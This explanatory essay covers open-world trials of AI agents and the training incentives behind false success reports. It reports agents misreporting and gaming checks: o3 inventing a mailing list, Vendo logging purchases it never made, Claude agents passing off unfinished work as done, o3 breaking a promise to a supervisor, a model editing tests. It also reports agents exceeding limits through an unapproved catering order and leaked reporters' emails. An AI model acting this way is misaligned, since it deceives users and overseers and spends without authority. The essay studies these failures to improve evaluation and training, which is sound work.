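Graders can use a rubric to judge whether a plan for a party is sound, but not to establish that anybody comes. In May 2025, four AI agents in the AI Village took on the goal "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person". The AI Village is a public experiment by the group AI Digest, in which each agent has its own computer and all of them share a chat that visitors can join. On June 18, 23 people gathered in a San Francisco park to hear the story. AI Digest celebrated this as the first AI-organised event, though it failed to meet the agents' goal of 100 people.

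### The mailing list that never existed

The agents were built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, and worked two hours a day. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* says finding a venue was mainly o3's job. Over 26 days, o3 sent one email to a venue, and the two Claude agents sent seven between them. The agents had no money, but o3 had made up a budget, so Sonnet negotiated with one venue until it learned the price was $7,500. The Oakland library had a free room, but the library closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays and the agents planned to start their event at 7.

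o3 invented a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name. All four agents spent the next four days trying to recover the missing addresses, even though several people told them the list had never existed. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, adds that o3 reported digital fingerprints for files that didn't exist. Opus eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the project's helpdesk.

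A grader that checked only whether the file existed would have passed this step. The agents made a similar mistake because they had saved one another's claims in memory as facts and trusted these notes over the people who corrected them. A benchmark that tests one agent at a time and resets everything after each run can't produce this failure, which took several agents and several days to develop.

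### How much of the event was the agents' work?

The agents wrote the story, made the slides and the website, publicised the event on Twitter and sent a feedback survey. During the performance, someone noticed that a slide was missing some text, and Opus rewrote the slide while the audience waited.

People did much of the remaining work. AI Digest's staff told the agents to give up the venue search and pick a public park, and o3 chose Dolores Park. Visitors to the chat offered to phone the library, pointed out that it took bookings online, and taught the agents to paste links instead of retyping them from memory. Somebody reported that the sign-up form didn't work, and Sonnet fixed it. The staff also provided a person to livestream the event. Other visitors distracted the agents with cat pictures and requests for emails about budgies.

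Not all of this help should count against the agents. Sonnet asked on Twitter for someone to run the evening, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. A human organiser would recruit a host in the same way, so this was part of doing the job well. The staff's order to stop looking for a venue should count against the agents, because the staff stepped in after weeks of failure and without them there might have been no event.

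The recap gives 23 guests and three pizzas, while the timeline gives "approximately 25" guests and two pizzas. The timeline carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies, and its attendance figure looks like a rounded version of the recap's. But it also quotes a message a guest sent that night mentioning two pizzas. The best-supported figures are therefore 23 guests and two pizzas.

The pizzas arrived by coincidence. A visitor to the chat had suggested that the agents order food, Schiavo asked for cheese pizza, and Opus tried to order some. Cheese pizzas arrived a few minutes later, but they were leftovers from a group of runners nearby who knew nothing about the agents. The guest later wrote to Opus, "You didn't order anything".

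Even a grader that checked that the food arrived would wrongly pass this. The right food reached the right people at the right time, but no order existed. A grader also has to check that the pizza came from an order the agent placed.

### A second event with newer models

In June 2026, AI Digest gave a similar task to agents built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6. The agents had five days to organise an event in San Francisco, with no attendance target. According to AI Digest's summary, which was again written by a model and carries the same warning, more than 70 people signed up and 15 came.

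The newer agents were better at checking their work. Opus 4.8 noticed that the venue's address was wrong before it went onto the flyers. Claude Fable 5, which joined on the second day, went through all the materials as an imaginary shy guest and found faults, including outdated times on the schedule sign. But the agents still struggled with the live event. Kimi K2.6 missed its cue twice. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, one agent called it a utility knife, another called it cloth or a strap, and a third called it a blank white rectangle.

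The 2026 event doesn't show whether newer agents can find a venue, which was the hardest part in 2025, because Schiavo, whom AI Digest had assigned to help from the start, offered them a choice of two. She also signed the rental agreement, did the shopping, tested the equipment and hosted the evening.

Attendance is a poor way to compare the two teams. The older agents drew 23 people and the newer ones 15, but the older agents had about a month to prepare and the novelty of holding the first such event. Sign-ups are an even worse measure. Only eight people had signed up two days before the 2025 event, and 23 came. In 2026, about four in five of the people who signed up didn't come. Grading by sign-ups alone would have made the 2026 event look several times more successful than the first.

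The newer team also lost a member, Fable 5, hours before the doors opened, when Anthropic suspended access to it because of a US government export order.

### The meetup in Manchester

According to the website of OpenClaw Manchester (2026), a free technology meetup held on April 1, an agent called Gaskell organised the event "entirely". Semafor's *How I jailbroke an AI agent*, published before the event, describes a team of seven agents overseen by three people. Khubair Nazir, a 19-year-old student, was behind the project.

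Gaskell emailed a Semafor reporter to offer an exclusive story, but it had offered the same "exclusive" to other reporters. When the reporter asked who they were, Gaskell refused to say, claiming its media list was confidential. The reporter then asked for the raw logs of its actions, and Gaskell sent the names along with some of the emails.

The logs also showed that another agent had placed a £1,426 catering order without approval, after which it lost its access to email. If the task had been to order catering, a check of the caterer's records might have passed this run, because the order existed. The caterer's confirmation can't show whether anyone authorised the order, so a grader also needs a record of what the agent had permission to spend.

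Much of the organising succeeded, whoever did it. The website lists a hotel as the venue, three sponsors and five human speakers. But the word "entirely" is unsupported without a record of what the three overseers did.

### Publishing an app through Apple's review

In April 2026, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, gave trials like these a name and tried to make them more systematic. An open-world evaluation typically has five features:

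- The agent works in a real setting.
- The task would take a person days or weeks.
- There are only a few tasks, often just one.
- People may step in when the agent gets stuck.
- The researchers judge the run mainly by reading its logs, not by an average score.

These criteria are loose, and Kapoor and colleagues also count some trials in closed environments, such as one in which an agent played a Pokémon game.

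The researchers began their project, CRUX, by asking an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and the control program OpenClaw. The researchers kept the programming easy because they wanted to know whether the agent could handle Apple's forms, certificates, privacy rules and human reviewers. The run counted as a success if the app appeared in the store, and they logged every time they had to help.

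The agent built a breathing-exercise app and submitted it in 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. Building and submitting the app cost about $25, but the whole run cost about $1,000, because the agent checked for news from Apple every five minutes. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost about $8,400. An agent that orders dinner in the morning and waits for messages until seven would also run up costs while waiting, though smaller ones.

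Kapoor and colleagues report that the agent made two errors. It couldn't find login details that they had already given it, and it invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the real one. They intervened five times, but only the intervention over the login details was the agent's fault. The other four resulted from Apple's requirements, such as a login step that software isn't allowed to complete, or from flaws in the test setup, such as a crash of the control program. Preparing the setup also took about eight hours of human work and $50.

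Apple's approval is strong evidence because its reviewers had no stake in the experiment, but it covers only what they checked. The app passed review with the false phone number, a sound switch that does nothing, and a store screenshot with visible formatting errors. The researchers didn't notice the phone number until a later reading of the logs. They had told the agent that it was in a test, which may be why it thought a fictional number was acceptable.

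In July 2026, CRUX published a trial of agents on AI research. The agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the work. The researchers then repeated the trial with a second model and control program and saw the same failures, so the problems weren't peculiar to one setup.

### Running a business for profit

Money seems to be a clearer measure of success than attendance. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to generate profits, and they included a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

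The first version of Claudius, built on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, in which the researchers used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, such as a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. They also told it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

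The researchers also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to be lenient with customers but approved about eight times as many. Its reports were also unreliable. In a message that Anthropic published, Cash reported a gap of $12,287.25 between current revenue and the quarterly target, but the gap calculated from its own figures is $12,350.80.

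Claudius made its profits with human help, so they aren't evidence that it could run the shop alone. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and sorted out disputes with customers, and Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything. Two agents were ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price until an employee told them that US law forbids such deals. Wall Street Journal journalists tested the shop in their newsroom and persuaded the agent to give everything away.

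Lukas Petersson, co-founder of Andon Labs, is now much more positive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, quotes him doubting that people could do much better than the agent. He gave no figures, and he was speaking for the company that runs the agent.

The same article describes a less successful trial, in which around 25 Fortune magazine journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy items for a conference. Faced with dozens of requests at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. The night before the conference, it ordered everything in a rush. The goods arrived just in time, but anyone who had relied on Vendo's notes a few days earlier would have been misled about what it had bought.

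Larger businesses have done worse. In April 2026, KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Andon Labs had given an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. Five months after the opening, the shop was still losing money, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reports losses but says the staff were content.

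Andon Labs put an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café in Stockholm. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona arranged electricity, internet and a permit for outdoor tables. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, 6,000 napkins and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. After about a month, the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget, though some of that went on setup. In November, Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, found that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

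An agent can't easily fake sales, since a customer has to pay, but profit depends on more than the agent. A café can fail because of its rent or location, and many new businesses run by people lose money at first. Some customers may also come only because an AI is in charge. Without a similar café run by a person on the same budget, nobody can tell how much of the loss Mona caused. The gloves and tomatoes are better evidence about Mona, because buying them wouldn't have made sense in any location or season.

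### How to make a single trial informative

The most useful of these trials had a success condition set in advance, and someone outside the team could check whether the agent had met it. Even these checks left something out each time.

| Trial | Condition for success | Who could confirm it | What the confirmation left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village event, 2025 | 100 guests | People in the park | Who had found the venue and brought the pizza |
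| iPhone app | Publication in the App Store | Apple | The invented phone number and the broken switch |
| Anthropic's office shop | Profit | Customers and suppliers | The work that people did for free |
| Fortune's conference | Delivery of the requested items | The people who received them | The false notes and the last-minute rush |

A log of human help fills some of these gaps. It is more useful if it records who started each intervention and why, because recruiting a host is different from being rescued by staff. Kapoor and colleagues also separate help that the agent should not have needed from help that the rules required. Without that distinction, the five human interventions would make their agent look less capable than it was.

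Reading the logs closely fills other gaps, such as the phone number, but it is never complete. The log of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than anyone can read. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing the logs so that others can search them. They also suggest having a second agent watch the run and possibly stop false statements before they reach anyone outside.

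Stating exactly what a trial measures also prevents arguments afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a web browser built by hundreds of agents over a week. It was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for days, but disappointing to people who expected a browser they could use. The question "Can agents organise an event?" is similarly vague. "Organise" could mean writing invitations, finding a room or attracting 100 guests, and the 2025 agents would get a different mark for each.

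### What one success or failure can prove

One objection to these trials is that each is a sample of one. An agent with only a 5% chance of publishing an app could still succeed on its first attempt. If 20 teams each tried a different task with a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 64%, and any team that did would be the most likely to write about it.

Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't be used to compare the accuracy of models, because two runs by the same agent may differ more than two agents do. They recommend such trials to find out what agents can do under favourable conditions, so that others have time to prepare. One published app is enough to show that an agent can get through Apple's review with little help. Even if only one attempt in five succeeds, Apple has reason to prepare for large numbers of automated submissions,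 because a spammer can try again.

This argument works only if the agent caused the success. One app in the store shows that an agent can get an app through review. The two pizzas would have arrived anyway, so they aren't evidence of what an agent can do.

A handful of trials will reveal most of the common failures but few of the rare ones. By the same formula as pass@k, a failure that affects half of all runs has a 97% chance of appearing at least once in five independent trials, while one that affects 1% of runs has a 5% chance. False records, such as the mailing list and Vendo's notes, turned up in trials by different teams with different models, so they are probably common in long tasks. There are too few trials to measure the rate, which requires hundreds of graded runs like those Advani used to measure false success.

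### Who pays for the mistakes?

Real trials also involve people who never agreed to take part. A venue's staff negotiated with Sonnet over money that didn't exist. Several reporters were offered a false "exclusive", and Gaskell then passed some of their emails to a competitor. Kapoor and colleagues mention that agents in the AI Village have tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Apple's reviewers spent time on the breathing app, and CRUX told the company about the experiment four weeks before publishing the results. ClawBench avoids most of these problems by blocking the final request, but it therefore can't be used to study what happens afterwards.

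The stakes are higher when an agent manages people. In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that people reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. This protects the workers, but it also means the trial doesn't show what would have happened if Luna had acted alone.

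Most of the harm came from false statements, unapproved spending and wasted time. Researchers can limit these without giving up real trials by requiring a person's approval before an agent spends money or writes to a stranger, and by counting each request that person refuses as a failure by the agent. A restaurant order can do harm if the agent duplicates it, cancels it late or gets it wrong, but the restaurant loses nothing when it is paid in full for a dinner somebody eats.

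Asking for consent is harder, because a business that knows an order is a test may behave differently. As a compromise, researchers could recruit restaurants and venues that agree to receive some orders from agents over several months, without knowing which ones. The researchers would pay for every order and compensate the businesses for mistakes. If they also had people place some of the orders, they could see how often ordinary customers' orders go wrong. With enough orders, they could begin to estimate error rates.

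Until then, failures in real trials are most useful as ideas for cheaper tests. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using open-world evaluations to find tasks for new benchmarks. The mailing list case would make a good one. Researchers could put a false note about a missing file into an agent's memory, have a simulated colleague say that the file never existed, and count the runs in which the agent keeps searching. In another task, based on Vendo's trial, an agent would receive one, ten or 100 requests at once, and the grader would compare its notes with the shops' records after each purchase.

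## What happens to agents trained on graders that reward plausible results?

Developers also use graded tasks to train agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training program adjusts the model to make the behavior in high-reward attempts more likely. In a widely used version called GRPO, the program compares each reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task.

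A false pass on a benchmark makes one score too high, but in training it also makes the agent more likely to repeat the behavior, because an invented order that passes gets the same reward as a real one.

### How false reports can take over

Suppose an agent has two ways to handle the dinner task. It can try to place the order, which takes 40 steps and passes only 60% of the time because sites crash and restaurants sell out. Or it can look at two pages and write a convincing report of an order it never placed, which a model judge passes 70% of the time. Assume that the judge is always right about real attempts and that the agent initially writes false reports in 10% of its runs.

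In the first 100 runs, 54 of the 90 real attempts pass, along with 7 of the 10 false reports, so false reports make up 11.5% of the passing runs. In a simplified form of training, the agent's next round of runs has the same mix as the runs that passed. Because false reports pass 70% of the time and real attempts pass 60% of the time, the ratio of false reports to real attempts grows by a factor of 7/6 every round.

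| Round | Runs with a false report | Runs that pass | Runs that really order the dinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 61% | 54% |
| After 15 rounds | 53% | 65% | 28% |
| After 30 rounds | 92% | 69% | 5% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement. Real training is messier, but false reports still spread or die out depending on whether they pass more or less often than real work.

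Penalizing long runs can make false reports earn more than real work. If the developer subtracts 0.15 from the reward for a long run and 0.02 for a short one, real work that would otherwise average 0.60 earns 0.45, while a false report that passes only half the time averages 0.48.

Agents are most likely to learn to report false results on hard tasks, where real work seldom passes. Microsoft's Universal Verifier passed 8% of failed runs in one test. If false reports pass at that rate and real work succeeds 5% of the time, false reports are rewarded more often. An average false-pass rate also understates the risk, since training favours whichever kind of false report passes most often. Training can only reinforce such a report if the agent produces it at least once.

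### What one researcher saw in Claude models

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that oversell unfinished work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to be done. He calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the agent tries to appear successful, possibly at the expense of other goals. It happened mostly on tasks that were large, difficult or hard for a program to check.

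In one case, Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to restructure a program so that users could interrupt it. The agent wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed, and the agent presented the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, an agent ran a script to set up some computers, got error messages and reported that the task was done. Both times, the agent acknowledged the problem when Greenblatt asked about it.

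Greenblatt tried to keep the agent from ending its run before the work was done by requiring it to state that it had thoroughly completed the task and a checklist. Sometimes the agent stated this when it wasn't true. Having a second model review the work helped, but the first agent's write-up could mislead the reviewer. Runs in which the agent cheated and overstated its results sometimes looked better to the reviewer while achieving less. If a developer used such a reviewer as the grader in training, those runs would earn higher rewards.

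This evidence is mostly Greenblatt's own experience with two models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often left to work unsupervised for long periods on very hard problems. That use is unusual, and Greenblatt expects far less trouble when a programmer works closely with the agent on ordinary software. It is also hard to tell a misleading report from a lack of skill. The false-report rates measured in τ²-bench and OverclaimBench support the observation that agents overstate their work, but they don't test Greenblatt's explanation that companies reward the wrong behaviour when they grade hard-to-check tasks during training.

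Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on comparable tasks, but expected it to persist on work that even experts struggle to check. A task like ordering dinner is not hard to check if the grader can see the order.

### OpenAI's explanation for o3, and an experiment

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a similar explanation for o3, the model that invented a mailing list in the AI Village. o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions or reported unfinished tasks as complete. According to OpenAI, reinforcement learning can teach models to trick fallible graders, even when the models' reasoning shows uncertainty, because successful tricks earn a high reward. OpenAI also mentions deceptive text in the training data as a possible source, so rewarding such tricks is a plausible but unproven cause of o3's behaviour.

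*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether o3's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only the preferences, so they contain no examples of bad behaviour for the models to copy.

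The copies then faced a programming task that required a certain editing tool, but they had to promise a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version followed the grader much more closely than the early one. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern in a second test, where the model had to falsify reports to succeed. They also used documents about harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. When the grader wasn't one of the two sides, the results changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents.

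Another experiment tested models trained with faulty graders more directly. Redwood Research supplied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned, through reinforcement learning, to pass programming tasks by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, reversing the grader's supposed preference changed how often the original model used a particular coding style by an average of 33 percentage points. The change was 86 points for the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, similar training increased the change from 2 points to 15. To separate the effect of the faulty tests from that of reinforcement learning in general, researchers would need to give another copy the same training with tests it couldn't edit.

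The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. They show what that kind of training can produce, but not how often a released shopping agent follows an imagined grader.

### Habit or pursuit of reward?

An agent can behave in ways that earn high rewards without representing the grader. If cheerful closing messages passed more often in training, the agent may have picked up a habit of writing them. It would then write "All set!" even to a user who has asked for bad news first.

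Several of Greenblatt's observations fit this reading. The agents kept stopping early after Greenblatt told them not to, and they usually admitted that work was missing as soon as they were asked. You would expect an agent that aimed to look successful to keep hiding the missing work. Greenblatt also suspects that much of the behaviour comes from a mix of learned tendencies rather than a single aim. And an agent that always sought a grader's approval would waste much of its time on ordinary tasks looking for a grader that doesn't exist.

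Fixed habits can't easily explain the o3 results, though. A habit of breaking promises should have appeared about equally often in both copies, but the late version's rate fell from 87% to 9% when the grader's supposed preference changed. Both readings may be right about different cases. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary by type of task. They didn't test the final reports of released agents.

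The same method could show whether agents make false reports out of habit or in pursuit of reward. Researchers could train one copy of an agent on documents in which graders check reports against the records and users prefer good news, and another on documents in which those roles are swapped. They would then give both copies bookings that are bound to fail. Equal rates of false success reports would suggest habit, while a much higher rate in the copy whose documents say graders prefer good news would suggest pursuit of reward. The researchers would have to confirm that the agents recalled the documents during the task, because agents in some of Højmark and colleagues' tests often didn't.

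A simpler option is the experiment that Advani's telecom results call for, which would vary only whether the customer can check the agent's work.

How far a benchmark can be trusted depends on whether the agent learned a habit of misreporting or learned to pursue reward. A habit should appear about as often in a test as in similar real use. But an agent that pursues reward might report truthfully in a benchmark that obviously checks the records, then mislead a customer who has no way to check, so strict grading would make it look more honest than it is.

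### What better checks achieved

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B using ThinkingBox's grade of the final records as the reward. Its single-run score on the ThinkingBox benchmark rose from 51.70% to 60.78%, slightly above GPT-6 Astra's 58.31%. The biggest gain was at the bank's help desk, from 47.88% to 62.40%, and the smallest was at the online shop, from 64.03% to 67.91%. A much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, rose from 5.65% to 13.33%.

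The records therefore work as a training signal. It is less clear how well the gains carry over to other services, because both the reward and the test came from ThinkingBox, and the model may have partly learned ThinkingBox's tools and policies. Training another copy of the model on a model judge's verdicts instead would show how much the record check itself contributed.

A grader that checks only the final records still misses false statements by the agent. *EnvOpt* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a set of training tasks and checks that a coding agent, Codex with GPT-6 Astra, wrote for smaller models. One task was to deliver some audio clips by an approved route and report the delivery status accurately. In two recorded runs, the model attempting the task tried to deliver the clips without permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. In one run the model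 then apologised for the error, but in the other it claimed that the clips had been delivered. The model later got permission and delivered the clips correctly in both runs, and both earned the full reward because the check didn't cover the messages.

All the recorded attempts at this task earned full reward. GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts, so it would have neither encouraged nor discouraged the false claim. If other attempts in the group had failed, training would have reinforced the apology and the false claim equally.

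EnvOpt, the researchers' own system, adds an independent review of each task and its check. The reviewed check for one file-archiving task compares all the final files with the expected ones and inspects the order of the agent's actions. In another task, the booking reference is ambiguous, and the agent has to ask which booking the user means before cancelling one, so a lucky guess no longer passes.

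Qwen3-4B, one of the smaller models, scored 31.9% on τ²-bench before training. Training on tasks from the coding agent alone lowered its score to 21.6%, while training with EnvOpt instead raised it to 50.6%. EnvOpt also changes how the system analyses failures and uses feedback, so better checks explain only part of the difference.

### Rewarding a truthful report

A developer could add a check that the agent's report is true, as ThinkingBox does in some of its 30 tasks that grade the final message. A false claim then fails a run that would otherwise pass. But under an all-or-nothing verdict, a run with the wrong records earns zero whether the agent admits the failure or hides it. To encourage admissions, the developer would have to score the report separately.

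Suppose an agent gets a reward of 0.2 for admitting a failure. If it falsely claims success, it gets 1 when the judge accepts the claim, which happens 70% of the time, and a penalty of p otherwise. The average reward for a false claim is then 0.7 − 0.3p.

| Penalty if caught | Average reward for a false claim | Reward for admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

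With this judge, an agent earns more by reporting honestly only if the penalty is above about 1.67. But a heavy penalty can discourage true reports of success if the judge sometimes rejects them. If it rejects 30% of them, a penalty of 2 reduces their average reward to 0.10, and the agent would earn more by reporting a failure. A more accurate check avoids this problem. If only 10% of false claims pass, they earn 0.10 on average without any penalty, which is already less than the reward for reporting a failure.

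OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, o3's successor, tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some programming tasks needed network access that the model didn't have, some web tools returned only errors, and some questions referred to a missing image. Because the developers had created these obstacles, they knew which claims of success had to be false and could check them accurately without a better judge.

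| Where OpenAI measured deception | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Web browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Sample of conversations representative of real use | about 4.8% | about 2.1% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training, so they probably overstate its effect. On the last test, which is more informative, the rate fell by a little over half. A program that reads the models' private reasoning flagged those cases, and in an internal test about 81% of its flags were correct. The two models also differ in other ways, so the honesty training may not explain the whole improvement. OpenAI still ran these tests on GPT-5.4 Thinking, and by then had expanded them to cover two behaviours found in GPT-5.1 Thinking, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid citations.

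Rewarding admissions of failure can also teach an agent to give up. Suppose success earns 1 and an admission earns 0.2. An agent that succeeds 60% of the time and admits its failures earns 0.68 on average, well above the 0.2 it would get for quitting at once. On a task it can complete only 5% of the time, trying earns 0.24, so a deduction for effort of more than 0.04 would make quitting the better choice. Developers can limit this by mixing impossible tasks with difficult but possible ones, and rewarding an admission only when the task was impossible or the agent made a serious attempt.

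An agent may also learn to write reports so vague that they are hard to mark wrong, such as "I've taken care of dinner." For bookings and purchases, the developer can require the order number, date, total and current status, which a program can compare with the records. The agent should also be able to mark an item as unconfirmed without losing reward, for example when the restaurant hasn't yet replied about the nuts.
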